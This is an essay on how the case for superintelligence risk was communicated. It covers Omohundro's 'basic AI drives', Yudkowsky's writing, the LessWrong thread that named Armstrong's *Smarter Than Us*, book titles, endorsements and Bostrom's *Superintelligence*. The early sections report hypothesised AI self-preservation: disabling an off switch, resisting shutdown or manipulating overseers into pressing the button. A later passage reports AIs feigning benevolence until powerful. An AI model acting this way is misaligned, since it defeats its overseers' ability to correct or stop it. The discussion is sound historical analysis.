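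Omohundro also had to explain why a machine would calculate like this. He relied on a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A machine that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such faults. He allowed some exceptions, such as a goal that refers to the machine's own stored goal, but thought them too odd to matter much in practice.

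The argument implies that a machine would not need a survival instinct or an evil programmer to defend itself. It still met a hostile reception. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled people standing up in his lectures, "red in the face", to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising or that his point applied only to evolved systems. He had expected them to agree and start designing safer systems, and noted that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea.

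His vocabulary did not help, because he called these tendencies "drives" and said the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", an odd comparison for someone who wants to show that no human motive is involved. When his work reached the news in 2014, the political website Hot Air ran an extract under the headline *Why there will be a robot uprising*. The extract summed up his argument as a claim that a more logical robot is more likely "to fight you to the death".

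Some critics had better objections. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program searches only among chess positions. Its goal has no meaning outside them, so no amount of computing power would lead it to the strategy of disabling its off switch. This is correct about chess programs. Omohundro's conclusion holds only for systems that plan actions in the world and whose model of the world includes themselves. He had illustrated it with a chess-playing machine, although it was well known that such machines did not do this.

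*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a later Scientific American essay by critics of the risk argument, makes a weaker reply. It says that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they don't need a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we set. Omohundro would agree about the instinct, but in his account the machine protects itself to achieve the goal we set.

Adding an exception for the off switch is also difficult. Burden et al. describe how Soares and colleagues later analyzed a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine gets too little utility from being shut down, it resists. If it gets too much, it has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If its designers balance the two so that it is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and let itself be shut down unless they turn out very well.

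### Warning readers about themselves

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* begins by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He strongly recommended first reading his other chapter in the volume, on cognitive biases, because biases tend to get worse when information is sparse. Information on AI risk was sparse, with no accident statistics like those for asteroids and no established technical literature.

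Yudkowsky began with people's habit of imagining other minds as human. In an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, people said they believed God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake somewhat less often. Yudkowsky concluded that people picture an AI as human even when they consciously believe it isn't. If he was right, telling readers that AI is not like the Terminator would not be enough to stop them from imagining it that way.

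He then described what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, in which someone predicts a future full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them, without asking whether it would have any reason to. His first example was a crude version of the risk argument, that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore we should not build one. The second was the hope that AI will save millions of lives because it could. He put "Positive and Negative" in the title because people who underestimate intelligence will underestimate both the harm and the good it could do.

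Yudkowsky introduced the term "optimization process" so that he could discuss machines without guessing at their feelings. It means a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. He gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a strange city, where you can't predict the turns but can predict where you will end up. He then set out Friendly AI and the ways it might fail. Later in the chapter he answered people who thought that slow progress in AI meant there was no hurry, using the first nuclear reactor as a comparison. Physicists took years to build it, adding material layer by layer, but whether the reaction died out or grew depended on whether each fission set off slightly fewer or slightly more than one further fission on average. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold and then improve very fast.

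This order suits readers willing to examine their own reactions, and Yudkowsky examined his own reasoning too. Near the end he argued that civilisation must eventually become either smarter or extinct, then admitted that this argument commits the cheesecake fallacy. The order works less well for other readers, who have to get through a good deal of psychology before they learn what the danger is. An AI researcher may also not enjoy hearing that his doubts are probably a bias. Showing that people reason badly about AI doesn't support any particular conclusion about it, since people who warn of the danger are prone to the same errors.

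Yudkowsky wrote that, after the field's past embarrassments, AI researchers already thought it daring to discuss human-level AI, and that Friendly AI was two levels more daring than that.

### Leaving out the date

Good had guessed 1978 for his educated machine, and Vinge had given a range of years. Later advocates usually avoided dates and argued that if people build a superintelligence without first solving the problem of its goals, the result could be extinction. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues said at the start of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur. In 2016 Yudkowsky still refused to name a year and said that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either.

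A failed forecast cannot refute an argument put this way, and someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 can still accept it. But that person will ask why anyone should work on the problem now. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered that safety plans should allow for AI in the medium term, because unforeseen advances were possible and the stakes were high. Muehlhauser answered that the work would take decades.

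The World Economic Forum published Muehlhauser's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014, after Bostrom's book and remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had put the subject in the news. The first mistake was to think that the case for concern depends on AI arriving soon or improving exponentially. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. The second mistake was to think that people who raised the concern feared a machine that would suddenly "wake up" and want to kill us. They feared that it would wipe us out as a side effect of using all available resources for its goals.

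Advocates had been making both corrections for years. In its 2010 paper, the institute had distanced itself from Kurzweil's exponential curves and rejected the idea of a robot rebellion, and Bostrom had introduced his paperclip example in 2003. In late 2014, Muehlhauser still thought most of the new readers needed these corrections.

### One claim for three kinds of reader

The 2010 paper, Armstrong's book and Muehlhauser's article all claim that a superintelligence could destroy us without hating us, but they present this claim quite differently.

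| | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Armstrong's book, 2014 | Muehlhauser's article, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Possible collaborators and researchers | General readers | Readers following the news about AI |
| Picture rejected | Robots resentful of their low status | A strong, armoured Terminator | A machine that wakes up malicious |
| Main source of harm | People need resources that AIs could use for something else | AIs do what we say, which may not be what we mean | Extinction is a side effect of pursuing a goal |
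| Example | Harvesting all solar, chemical and nuclear energy | An AI that prepares every remark as if for a year | Making paperclips, winning an election, detecting terrorists |
| Support offered | Citations, mainly to Omohundro | A story and comparisons with animals | A survey and a quotation from Stuart Russell |

The 2010 paper is the most complete and the hardest to read. In two paragraphs it goes from scarce resources to AIs that might pretend to be benevolent until they are powerful enough to stop. It then explains that an intelligence explosion might be sudden because, by the time someone writes the software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. The paper cites a source for almost every step, which is useful to researchers, but it gives someone new to the subject little help in picturing what it describes.

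Armstrong kept the idea that power comes from intelligence and discussed it at much greater length. He dropped the jargon and added characters, jokes and a closing chapter called "That's Where You Come In". He also put much more emphasis on how hard it is to describe human values, which the 2010 paper covers in a numbered point about Friendly AI. General readers can recognise this difficulty because everyone has had an instruction misunderstood.

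Muehlhauser kept the point about resources almost unchanged, but dropped the sudden intelligence explosion, the deceptive AI and the term "Friendly AI", which were the parts most likely to sound like science fiction. He relied instead on other people's authority. Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, explains that a capable system would try to secure its own existence and resources to succeed at its task. This is Omohundro's argument, but a sceptical reader would find it harder to dismiss coming from Russell. Muehlhauser also reported that the surveyed AI scientists gave existential catastrophe an average probability of just 8%. He admitted that his points did not establish a serious threat, because the technical problem might be easier than it looked, or the world might cooperate as it did over the ozone layer.

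His version requires the reader to believe the least. At step 2 of the argument, he reports that AI scientists expected superintelligence within a few decades of human-level AI, but he doesn't explain why human-level AI would lead to it.

### Whether the denials brought the film back

Telling readers to forget the Terminator also reminds them of it. MIRI's *New eBook* (2014) announced Armstrong's book with the words "Forget lumbering Terminators". In the LessWrong thread, one commenter advised keeping anything that resembled the film out of the title, except as a contrast. Another defended the opening chapter as a way to attract bright laypeople and then take apart their assumptions. A third, who had not yet read the other replies, proposed the title "Preventing Skynet" and explained that it was the first thing that came to mind after seeing the words "Terminator versus the AI". The association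 arose even on a forum where people had discussed the subject for years.

Editors also associated the danger with films. One site published Armstrong's August 2014 article, whose first sentence denies any resemblance to the Terminator, with a caption joking that the author had expected the machines to look more like Scarlett Johansson. TechCentral reprinted it as *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014), under a picture of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*.

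The denials did remind readers of the films, but they were probably not the main reason the films kept coming up. Muehlhauser's article never mentions the Terminator or any other film, yet the World Economic Forum illustrated it with a humanoid robot's hand. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, opens with golems and science fiction before it reaches the philosophy. Wilks went further and argued that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea. Nobody seems to have compared how well similar groups of readers understood the argument with and without the Terminator. The contrast with the film probably did little harm among general readers, who had it in mind anyway, but AI researchers were more likely to take it as a sign of what kind of book they were reading.

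## Choosing book titles

Many people see a book's title but never open the book. A title about superintelligence has to interest these people without making them think of killer robots or suspect that the author is a crank. In September 2013, MIRI asked LessWrong's users for a catchier name for Armstrong's short book, which had the working title "AI-Risk Primer". The replies to *Help us name a short primer on AI risk!* contain dozens of titles and a running argument about how strangers would react to them.

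### Plain, alarming and joking proposals

Some users proposed plain descriptions. The user cousin_it suggested "Artificial intelligence as a danger to mankind", because people who had never heard of AI risk would understand it. The organiser of the thread thought this "pretty good" if MIRI wanted to emphasise the danger. Another user objected that "X as a Y" was an academic idiom and wrong for general readers. A third thought "mankind" might draw accusations of sexism and offered "AI's Promise and Peril for Humanity", which would also avoid implying that nobody should ever build AI, but admitted that "promise and peril" was Kurzweil's phrase. Although outsiders had often confused MIRI with Kurzweil, MIRI later used almost the same words to announce the finished book, asking what "promises—and perils" the machines would present.

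Others tried to frighten the reader, proposing "The Last Machine: Why Artificial Intelligence Might Just Wipe Us All Out", "Like Bugs to Them: The Coming Rise of Super-Intelligent AI" and "Humans vs Machines—a Battle we could not win". Titles like these make the stakes clear at once, but Armstrong wrote his first chapter to dispel the picture of a battle between humans and machines. One user wanted to avoid anything that sounded like fear-mongering and preferred "Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

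The largest group of readers seem to have suggested titles for fun. Their suggestions included "Cogito Ergo Doom", "Worse than Laser Eyes: The Real Risks of AI", "You Can't Spell Fail Without AI" and "Blue Screen of Death… Forever". The last refers to the error screen that Windows computers show when they crash. One reader would have been happy with just "Blue Screen of Death", because they saw some appeal in a book that doesn't take itself too seriously.

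Some of the joke titles were closer to the argument than the serious ones. "Risks of Artificial Intelligence" indicates that there is a danger but not what it is. "I'm sorry Dave, I'm doing exactly what you asked me" turns HAL 9000's refusal in *2001* into obedience, and Armstrong's main point was that obedience could be a problem. But only readers who already know both the film and the argument will get the joke and see why obedience would be bad.

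### Too flippant or too dull

The user gjm disliked "all the clever-clever titles" and thought they would probably restrict the audience. He pointed out that MIRI already had trouble persuading people to take the risk seriously, and that a title that was flippant, overblown, confusing or reminiscent of science fiction would make that harder. He recommended "Risks of artificial intelligence" or "Risks of machine intelligence". The book could explain in its preface that it was an introduction, so the title wouldn't need the word "primer".

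One reply to gjm pointed out that MIRI had apparently chosen to publish a book that was itself a little flippant and science-fictional, so an honest title ought to reflect that. Someone answered that the Terminator chapter was there to counter the association with science fiction. Another reply to gjm pointed out that a boring title "will restrict the audience in its own way". An author loses both the readers who are put off by a silly title and those who never notice a dull one, but will hear complaints only from the first group.

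The best title for a book depends on its intended readers. One commenter thought a title for bright laypeople should be "a bit jazzy", since it only has to make them want to read on. For a technical manual aimed at mathematicians and computer scientists, he agreed that anything resembling popular science would put readers off. He added that MIRI could publish two editions, with two titles and "differing amounts of LaTeX", the typesetting system that mathematicians use. The suggestion was partly a joke, but it would have solved the problem of finding a single title to suit both laypeople who need some encouragement and AI researchers who see the book on a colleague's desk.

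"Smarter Than Us" first appeared in the thread with the subtitle "an overview of AI Risk", in a list whose author warned that the suggestions leaned towards sensationalism. Another user liked it because the first three words "should knock the reader out of their comfort zone". The commenter who had warned gjm about boring titles thought "Smarter Than Us" was neither boring nor sensationalist, and said it sent shivers down the spine. He first credited the idea to "Michael", apparently Michael Anissimov, whom another commenter named as its source. He then corrected himself, saying Michael had only endorsed it.

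The commenter didn't explain how the title "Smarter Than Us" avoided both dangers. It contains no joke, film reference or forecast of doom, so a sceptic has little to mock, but it is still unsettling because "us" includes the reader. It also fits Armstrong's opening contrast between the Terminator and the laptop. Because the title doesn't mention the machine's goals, someone could take it as good news, just as people are pleased to have a doctor who is smarter than they are. They would have to read the book to learn why it might not be.

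### Words to leave out

Several users were more certain which words to avoid than which to use. They warned against "robot" because it "brings up the Terminator", and the user who had suggested "How Not To Be Killed By A Robot" withdrew the suggestion. But one reader said "Ethics for Robots" had caught his attention, though he then wondered whether MIRI would want to associate AI with robots at all.

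One commenter preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which he said "pattern-matches to too many non-serious things". MIRI had made the same substitution in its own name that January. Another commenter proposed dropping "intelligence" as well, because he thought many people believe that machines cannot be intelligent by definition and would stop reading at that word. He suggested "The Risks of General Purpose Software". He reasoned that today's computers are fully general hardware, able to run any program, and that an AI would be fully general software. People already know from viruses and other malware that it is very hard to stop a general-purpose computer from doing things its owner doesn't want, and he argued that a writer could build on that knowledge. He conceded that MIRI might have to alter the book to suit the title.

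Yudkowsky made the strongest objection, which was to the word "risk". The copy of the thread that is easiest to find doesn't show who wrote each comment, but the objector refers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as his own, and a later commenter concedes the point "to Eliezer". Yudkowsky called "risk" a defensive word that, in a discussion of future technology, signals that you are about to describe "possible threats that no amount of argument will talk you out of". He thought that only people who like hearing about risks would pick up such a book, and that they probably wouldn't like what was in it.

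Yudkowsky said that he had never spoken of "AI risk". This puzzled another user, and Yudkowsky seems to have guessed that the reason was his own chapter, which has "Global Risk" in its title and appeared in a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He answered that the phrase "AI risk" does not occur in the chapter's text, and added that he would have left "risk" out of the title if he had known in 2008 what he had since learned.

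Someone asked whether one word mattered that much, since anybody who heard about the book would soon learn that it was about risks from AI. They proposed "On the Safety of Artificial Intelligence Research" as a subtitle. Yudkowsky replied that "safety" had much the same problem, but to a lesser degree. Other suggestions in the thread used neither word, such as "What We Can Know About Powerful Artificial Intelligence" and "Friendly AI: Possible But Difficult". A commenter said that none of them seemed likely to grip people.

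Yudkowsky had a point about tone, since a book about "the risks of X" is usually against X, and he wanted people to build AI eventually, with the right goals. But he offered no evidence that readers react to the word "risk" as he did. When the institute was looking for a new name in 2012, one commenter had found "AI Risk Reduction" the most intuitive proposal, and cousin_it's guess about newcomers was another reason to state the danger outright. The people arguing in 2013 had all known the subject for some time, so none of them could easily tell how the word would strike a newcomer.

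### A vote instead of a test

One user asked whether MIRI could do market research. Another replied that it would be cheap to advertise the proposed titles through AdWords, Google's advertising system, link them to a page on MIRI's website and see which title drew the most clicks. He could do it himself with $40 of unused credit, but he wondered whether Muehlhauser or whoever was in charge would change the title because of the result. A third user expected that they would at least take it into account. The discussion stopped there, and nobody in the thread reported running the advertisements.

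MIRI published the book in February 2014 as *Smarter Than Us: The Rise of Machine Intelligence*. The LessWrong announcement, *"Smarter than us" is out!* (2014), thanks "those who voted on the name" but doesn't give the number of voters, the other options or the source of the subtitle. The subtitle uses "machine intelligence" and omits "risk", as commenters had urged, but MIRI may have chosen it for other reasons.

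The vote showed which title MIRI's supporters liked, but the book was not meant for them. Testing titles in advertisements would have reached strangers, but clicks would have measured only curiosity. Such a test might well have favoured "Why Artificial Intelligence Might Just Wipe Us All Out", without showing whether the people who clicked went on to read the book or believe it. Nobody appears to have tested how any title published before 2015 affected sales or persuasion, so claims that one worked better than another, including those made here, are guesses.

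### The titles that reached print

MIRI was publishing Armstrong's book itself, and the organiser of the thread promised to get his approval for the title, "unlike many publishers". Ten years earlier, Rees had called his book *Our Final Century?*. In the lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) said that his British publisher had deleted the question mark and that his American publisher had changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because "Americans seek instant gratification". He had been blunter in an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Martin Rees*, saying that the American publisher had "stupidly retitled" the book.

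The question mark mattered because Rees was not predicting extinction. He said in the lecture that he hadn't thought we would wipe ourselves out, only that we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. The British subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, but *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes a passage from the book that gives even odds, at best, that "our present civilisation" will last until 2100. A collapse from which people recover is not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, so the subtitle applied Rees's odds to a worse disaster than he had.

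Tickell, who reviewed *Our Final Century* for Times Higher Education, wrote that the publishers clearly wanted "to make our hair stand on end", and that they succeeded up to a point. He also expected many people to approach the book with scepticism because they had heard other forecasts of apocalypse that never came true. Newspaper critics were kinder to the text. The Evening Standard called Rees "alarming, certainly, but alarmist never", a line that the publisher still prints on its page for him. People who had seen only the cover could not make that distinction.

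The American edition of Rees (2003), *Our final hour*, reassured people in a different way. Its subtitle begins "a scientist's warning" and goes on to terror, error and environmental disaster. This identifies the source of the alarm as somebody with standing, which none of the later titles did. AI was only a small part of Rees's subject, but his book came out early and went to the same general readers that the advocates wanted to reach.

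| Title | Year and publisher | Intended readers | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) | 2003, Heinemann (Basic Books in the United States) | General readers | The end, with a deadline |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (earlier *Facing the Singularity*) | 2013, MIRI | General readers | An event that the reader has to face |
| *Our Final Invention* | 2013, St. Martin's Press | General readers | The end, brought about by something we make |
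| *Smarter Than Us* | 2014, MIRI | Readers without technical knowledge | The machine's advantage over us |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014, Oxford University Press | Academics and patient general readers | The kind of machine |

Muehlhauser changed his book's title within about a year. A biographical note from his time at the Singularity Institute, Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, still lists it as *Facing The Singularity*. By April 2013 the institute had dropped the word "Singularity", and MIRI's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013) used the new title without explaining the change. The old title was still in use in February 2014, when a supporter who had spent years asking MIRI for good introductory texts joined a discussion of Armstrong's book and recommended Muehlhauser's *Facing the Singularity* and Barrat's "The Final Invention". The first title was out of date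 and the second was slightly wrong. Casual readers were probably no better at remembering the titles than this supporter.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists the full title of Barrat's book as *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. The main title recalls Good's "last invention", but Good meant the phrase hopefully, and Barrat's subtitle rules out that reading. This is the most alarming of the titles that are chiefly about AI, and one of the clearest.

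Bostrom, by contrast, chose a single technical word, *Superintelligence*, as his title and *Paths, Dangers, Strategies* as his subtitle. The danger appears only in the subtitle, between the ways superintelligence might arrive and what people might do about it. Bostrom explained in the book why he preferred the term "superintelligence" to "singularity", but he may have had other reasons for the title. It suited a technical audience because an AI researcher could own the book without seeming to endorse a prophecy. It was harder for general readers, who had to work out what the word meant before they could see why it should worry them.

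None of the five titles mentions the machine's goals, though the whole argument depends on them. "Final" conveys the outcome, and "smarter" and "superintelligence" convey the machine's power, but readers have to open the book to learn how that power leads to that outcome. A short title probably couldn't have conveyed the goals, the power and the outcome together.

### Putting the conclusion in the title

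The earlier titles had named a subject or evoked a mood, but Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a complete sentence that the reader can accept or deny. The American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Like most of the advocates' writing since Good and Vinge, the title gives no date, but it is unusual in expressing no doubt.

Soares defended this approach in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his LessWrong announcement of the book. He wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and that he and Yudkowsky hoped to "break that logjam". The idea was that each person who speaks cautiously makes it harder for the next to speak plainly. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) that the title might turn some people off, but that somebody "just has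 to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds.

The dispute over the title was partly about how likely catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* puts MIRI's own estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at about 95 to 99%, and says that most people in AI safety think a catastrophe is perhaps 5, 15 or 30% likely. The title only slightly exaggerates MIRI's estimate, but is false by the lower ones. The reviewer, whose own figure was below 25%, thought both camps were sincere and did not want to adjust their message for publicity. He also noticed that each camp happened to believe its own message was the better publicity. The moderates thought caution kept them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thought the public was tired of hedged language and might respond to a clear case.

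Readers of Soares's announcement had the same argument. One approved of the title because he thought such an alarming idea would sound alarmist however it was presented, so an author may as well use plain English that nobody can misunderstand. He contrasted it with "AI safety", a term that other people had taken over for other purposes. Another took the title to express about 90% confidence in extinction, which he thought very few AI safety researchers had. He predicted that "almost everyone will just bounce off" and would have found "If anyone builds it, we lose control" easier to defend.

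A third reader doubted that people avoid books whose titles they disagree with. He gave the example of the economist Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Fifteen years earlier, when he knew nothing about the subject or the author and did not believe that voters were irrational, the title would have intrigued him and he might have bought the book. This seems right about people without a firm opinion, who made up most of the intended audience. It is less reassuring about experts, because an AI researcher who already thinks a title's claim is absurd can reject the book from its cover without reading any of the argument.

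Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a calmer subtitle in its British edition, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, than in its American one. An earlier British listing under Yudkowsky's name had *The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI*. When a British reader complained that the new subtitle was "a breath of stale air" next to the American one, the reply was that authors rarely have the final say over such things, and that publishers in each country "hopefully have decent intuitions about their markets". Soares said he had used focus groups, mostly of people who knew nothing about the subject, to fit the book to a broad audience, but he did not mention comparing titles.

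Some reviewers reacted to the certainty more than to the reasoning. Stephen Marche, in a New York Times review that Albergotti quotes, compared reading the book to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college". The book made Albergotti think, but he complained that there was no way to disprove its claim, which he judged "probably very unlikely" to come true. The title focused other reviewers on the thesis. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* begins by setting aside the usual reflections on the author and the cultural moment, on the grounds that the only question that matters about a book with such a thesis is whether it is correct. Rees's reviewers, by contrast, had spent some of their space on whether he was a doom merchant.

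The book reached the New York Times best-seller list on 5 October 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the title did not prevent large sales. It is hard to tell whether the title helped, because MIRI had spent months asking supporters to order early, had hired publicists and had an advertising budget. The reader who had predicted that the title would put off nearly everyone reckoned that about 10,000 copies in a week would be enough for the list, and that a book could sell that many even if 99% of the people who saw the title rejected it. Collier, who knew the subject well, observed in her critical review *More Was Possible* that the book was addressed to people who had never followed the debate, and said that she could not guess whether they would find it convincing.

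## Publishers, famous supporters and the press

People judge a book by its author and publisher as well as its title. Before 2014, much of the writing on the risk from superintelligence came from people without academic posts, and it appeared on blogs or on their own institute's website. AI researchers could ignore it without feeling that they had missed anything. Advocates tried several ways to overcome this before Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book.

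### Magazines, blogs and conferences

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when the magazine *Wired* published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000. Joy wrote that he began to worry after a conversation with Kurzweil. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might copy themselves, a danger that nuclear weapons don't pose. He wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

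The essay attracted much attention, partly because nobody could accuse Joy of ignorance about computers. But intelligent machines were only one of the three dangers he described, and his call to stop gave researchers nothing to work on. Three months later, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded an institute to build the kind of machine that Joy hoped to prevent.

Yudkowsky found most of his readers online. He wrote hundreds of essays about clear thinking, known as the Sequences, and later a long Harry Potter story whose hero reasons like a scientist. In 2012 Muehlhauser thought that these had made more people aware of AI risk than a set of precise academic papers normally would, and that the story had been surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. A long-standing supporter of the cause, reviewing Bostrom's book for Doof Media, recalls critics dismissing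 Yudkowsky in one line as a "high school dropout" who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.

The Singularity Summits let the institute appear alongside well-known people. They made a small profit and attracted some useful supporters, including a donor who joined the board. But speaking at a conference does not imply endorsing its organiser, and some of the best-known speakers seemed to disagree with the institute about the danger.

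### Academic journals

Academic publication was slower but harder to ridicule. According to notes of an interview with the institute's staff (Karnofsky, 2011), two of their colleagues were trying to get its ideas into academia "wherever they might fit", and the staff gave prestige as one of the reasons.

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had spoken at the 2009 Summit. He then wrote *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The paper turns step 2 of the risk argument into a chain of premises. Chalmers used "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level and "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

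1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ within centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them. The third premise develops Good's point that a machine cleverer than its makers is also better at designing machines. Chalmers noted that this premise assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains in design ability shrink, the series might level off well before AI++.

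When the argument is laid out like this, a critic can say exactly which premise is false. In 2012 the journal published a collection of replies from philosophers and AI researchers, which was more discussion than any academic journal had previously given the idea. Chalmers also differed from Kurzweil by suggesting a timescale of centuries, although he kept the word "singularity" in his title.

The advocates' philosophy papers did not impress every outsider. Holden Karnofsky, who conducted the 2011 interview, told the institute's staff that their papers were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view".

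### A donor's adviser asks for endorsements

Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and donors kept asking it about the Singularity Institute. He was unusually sympathetic for an outsider. In GiveWell (2010), a post on the organisation's blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He planned to attend that year's Summit, but he did not think that giving to the institute was a good use of a donor's money.

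In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that an AI with the wrong goals would be an existential risk. He knew too little about AI research to trust his own judgement of the institute's plans, so he looked at how better-qualified people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally tended to disagree with them for the same reasons he did. The institute's staff answered that Thiel and Tallinn supported them. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute raised the previous year. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none.

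Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents or commercially successful software. He thought that if the institute's staff had rare insight into AI, they should be able to produce something useful and harmless, like a better translation program. The staff replied that knowledge useful for building general AI might bring dangerous AI closer. This argument gave the institute a reason not to publish good AI research, which was the most obvious way to impress AI researchers.

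The following May he published a long critique on LessWrong. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected to the institute's argument before he turned to its standing:

- Even if the institute built an AI with goals that it had good reason to consider Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment first.
- The institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive there. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He thought advanced AI could work like the map, which would be much safer.
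- The institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. More specialised programs might change the world so much beforehand that any earlier theory of Friendliness would be useless.

Under the heading "Lack of impressive endorsements", Karnofsky argued that claims with such enormous implications should have won over more impressive people if the institute had argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had never seen either agree on record with the institute's specific views. After hearing both at Summits, he thought they disagreed with them. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil trusted transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky also complained that the staff published little and that somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

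An argument can lack endorsements because experts have rejected it or because they have never examined it. Karnofsky acknowledged this in 2011, when he told the staff that the best-placed people were "more or less ignoring you". The AI researcher who answered Kurzweil instead of the institute shows how experts could overlook the institute's argument. The missing endorsements were therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, but better evidence about whether this particular group deserved a donor's money.

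Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism of the institute as an organisation. He agreed that it generally lacked impressive endorsements, said that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get any, and promised to change that. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook, co-written by Russell, gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. A court had ordered the two former employees responsible for the theft to repay the money.

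Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would need the same kind of expert as a safe agent, because both have to model the world and the people in it. He also said that a tool could go wrong in less obvious ways. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

He also said the two institutes could divide the work. Bostrom's could offer Oxford's credibility, peer-reviewed papers and books from a university press, while his own could hire unusual people and try unusual things. Bostrom made a similar point in an interview that year, saying that an academic body found it easier to interest professors, young researchers, policymakers and the media. He was already writing a book that would test whether academic backing helped in this way.

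### The Oxford book

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes how *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about existential risks in general. Around 2009 Bostrom had sketched other chapters on subjects such as bioengineering and nanotechnology, but he came to find them less compelling as the AI chapter grew, and he eventually pasted that chapter into a new file. In November 2013 the trade magazine *The Bookseller* reported his deal with Oxford University Press under the headline "Superintelligent Swede snapped up by OUP". The book was published in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September.

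Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks", and blamed the lack of serious work partly on academics' fear of being mistaken for cranks. His book is accordingly full of qualifications. He warns that many of its points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones. Khatchadourian thought that Bostrom preferred laying out possibilities to arguing a case, but sensed an underlying argument and "perhaps a fear of being forthright about it".

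Bostrom later explained his purposes to the interviewer Andy Fitch. In Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he gives three:

- He wanted more people to take seriously the idea that success in AI would be arguably the most important event in history and might bring an existential risk.
- He wanted to break the problem of controlling a superintelligence into smaller ones, so that academics could see specific projects to work on.
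- He wanted to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future, so that they could decide better where to put the little research and attention available.

Bostrom told Fitch that he had no particular audience in mind and wrote for "an earlier version of myself", asking what he would once have found useful. He had studied physics, logic and computational neuroscience, and writing for a reader with that background may explain why some newspaper reviewers found the book difficult. The *Financial Times* complained of opaque language, and the *Telegraph* put "a hard read" in its headline, though its critic thought the effort worthwhile. *The Economist* said that much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still called it valuable.

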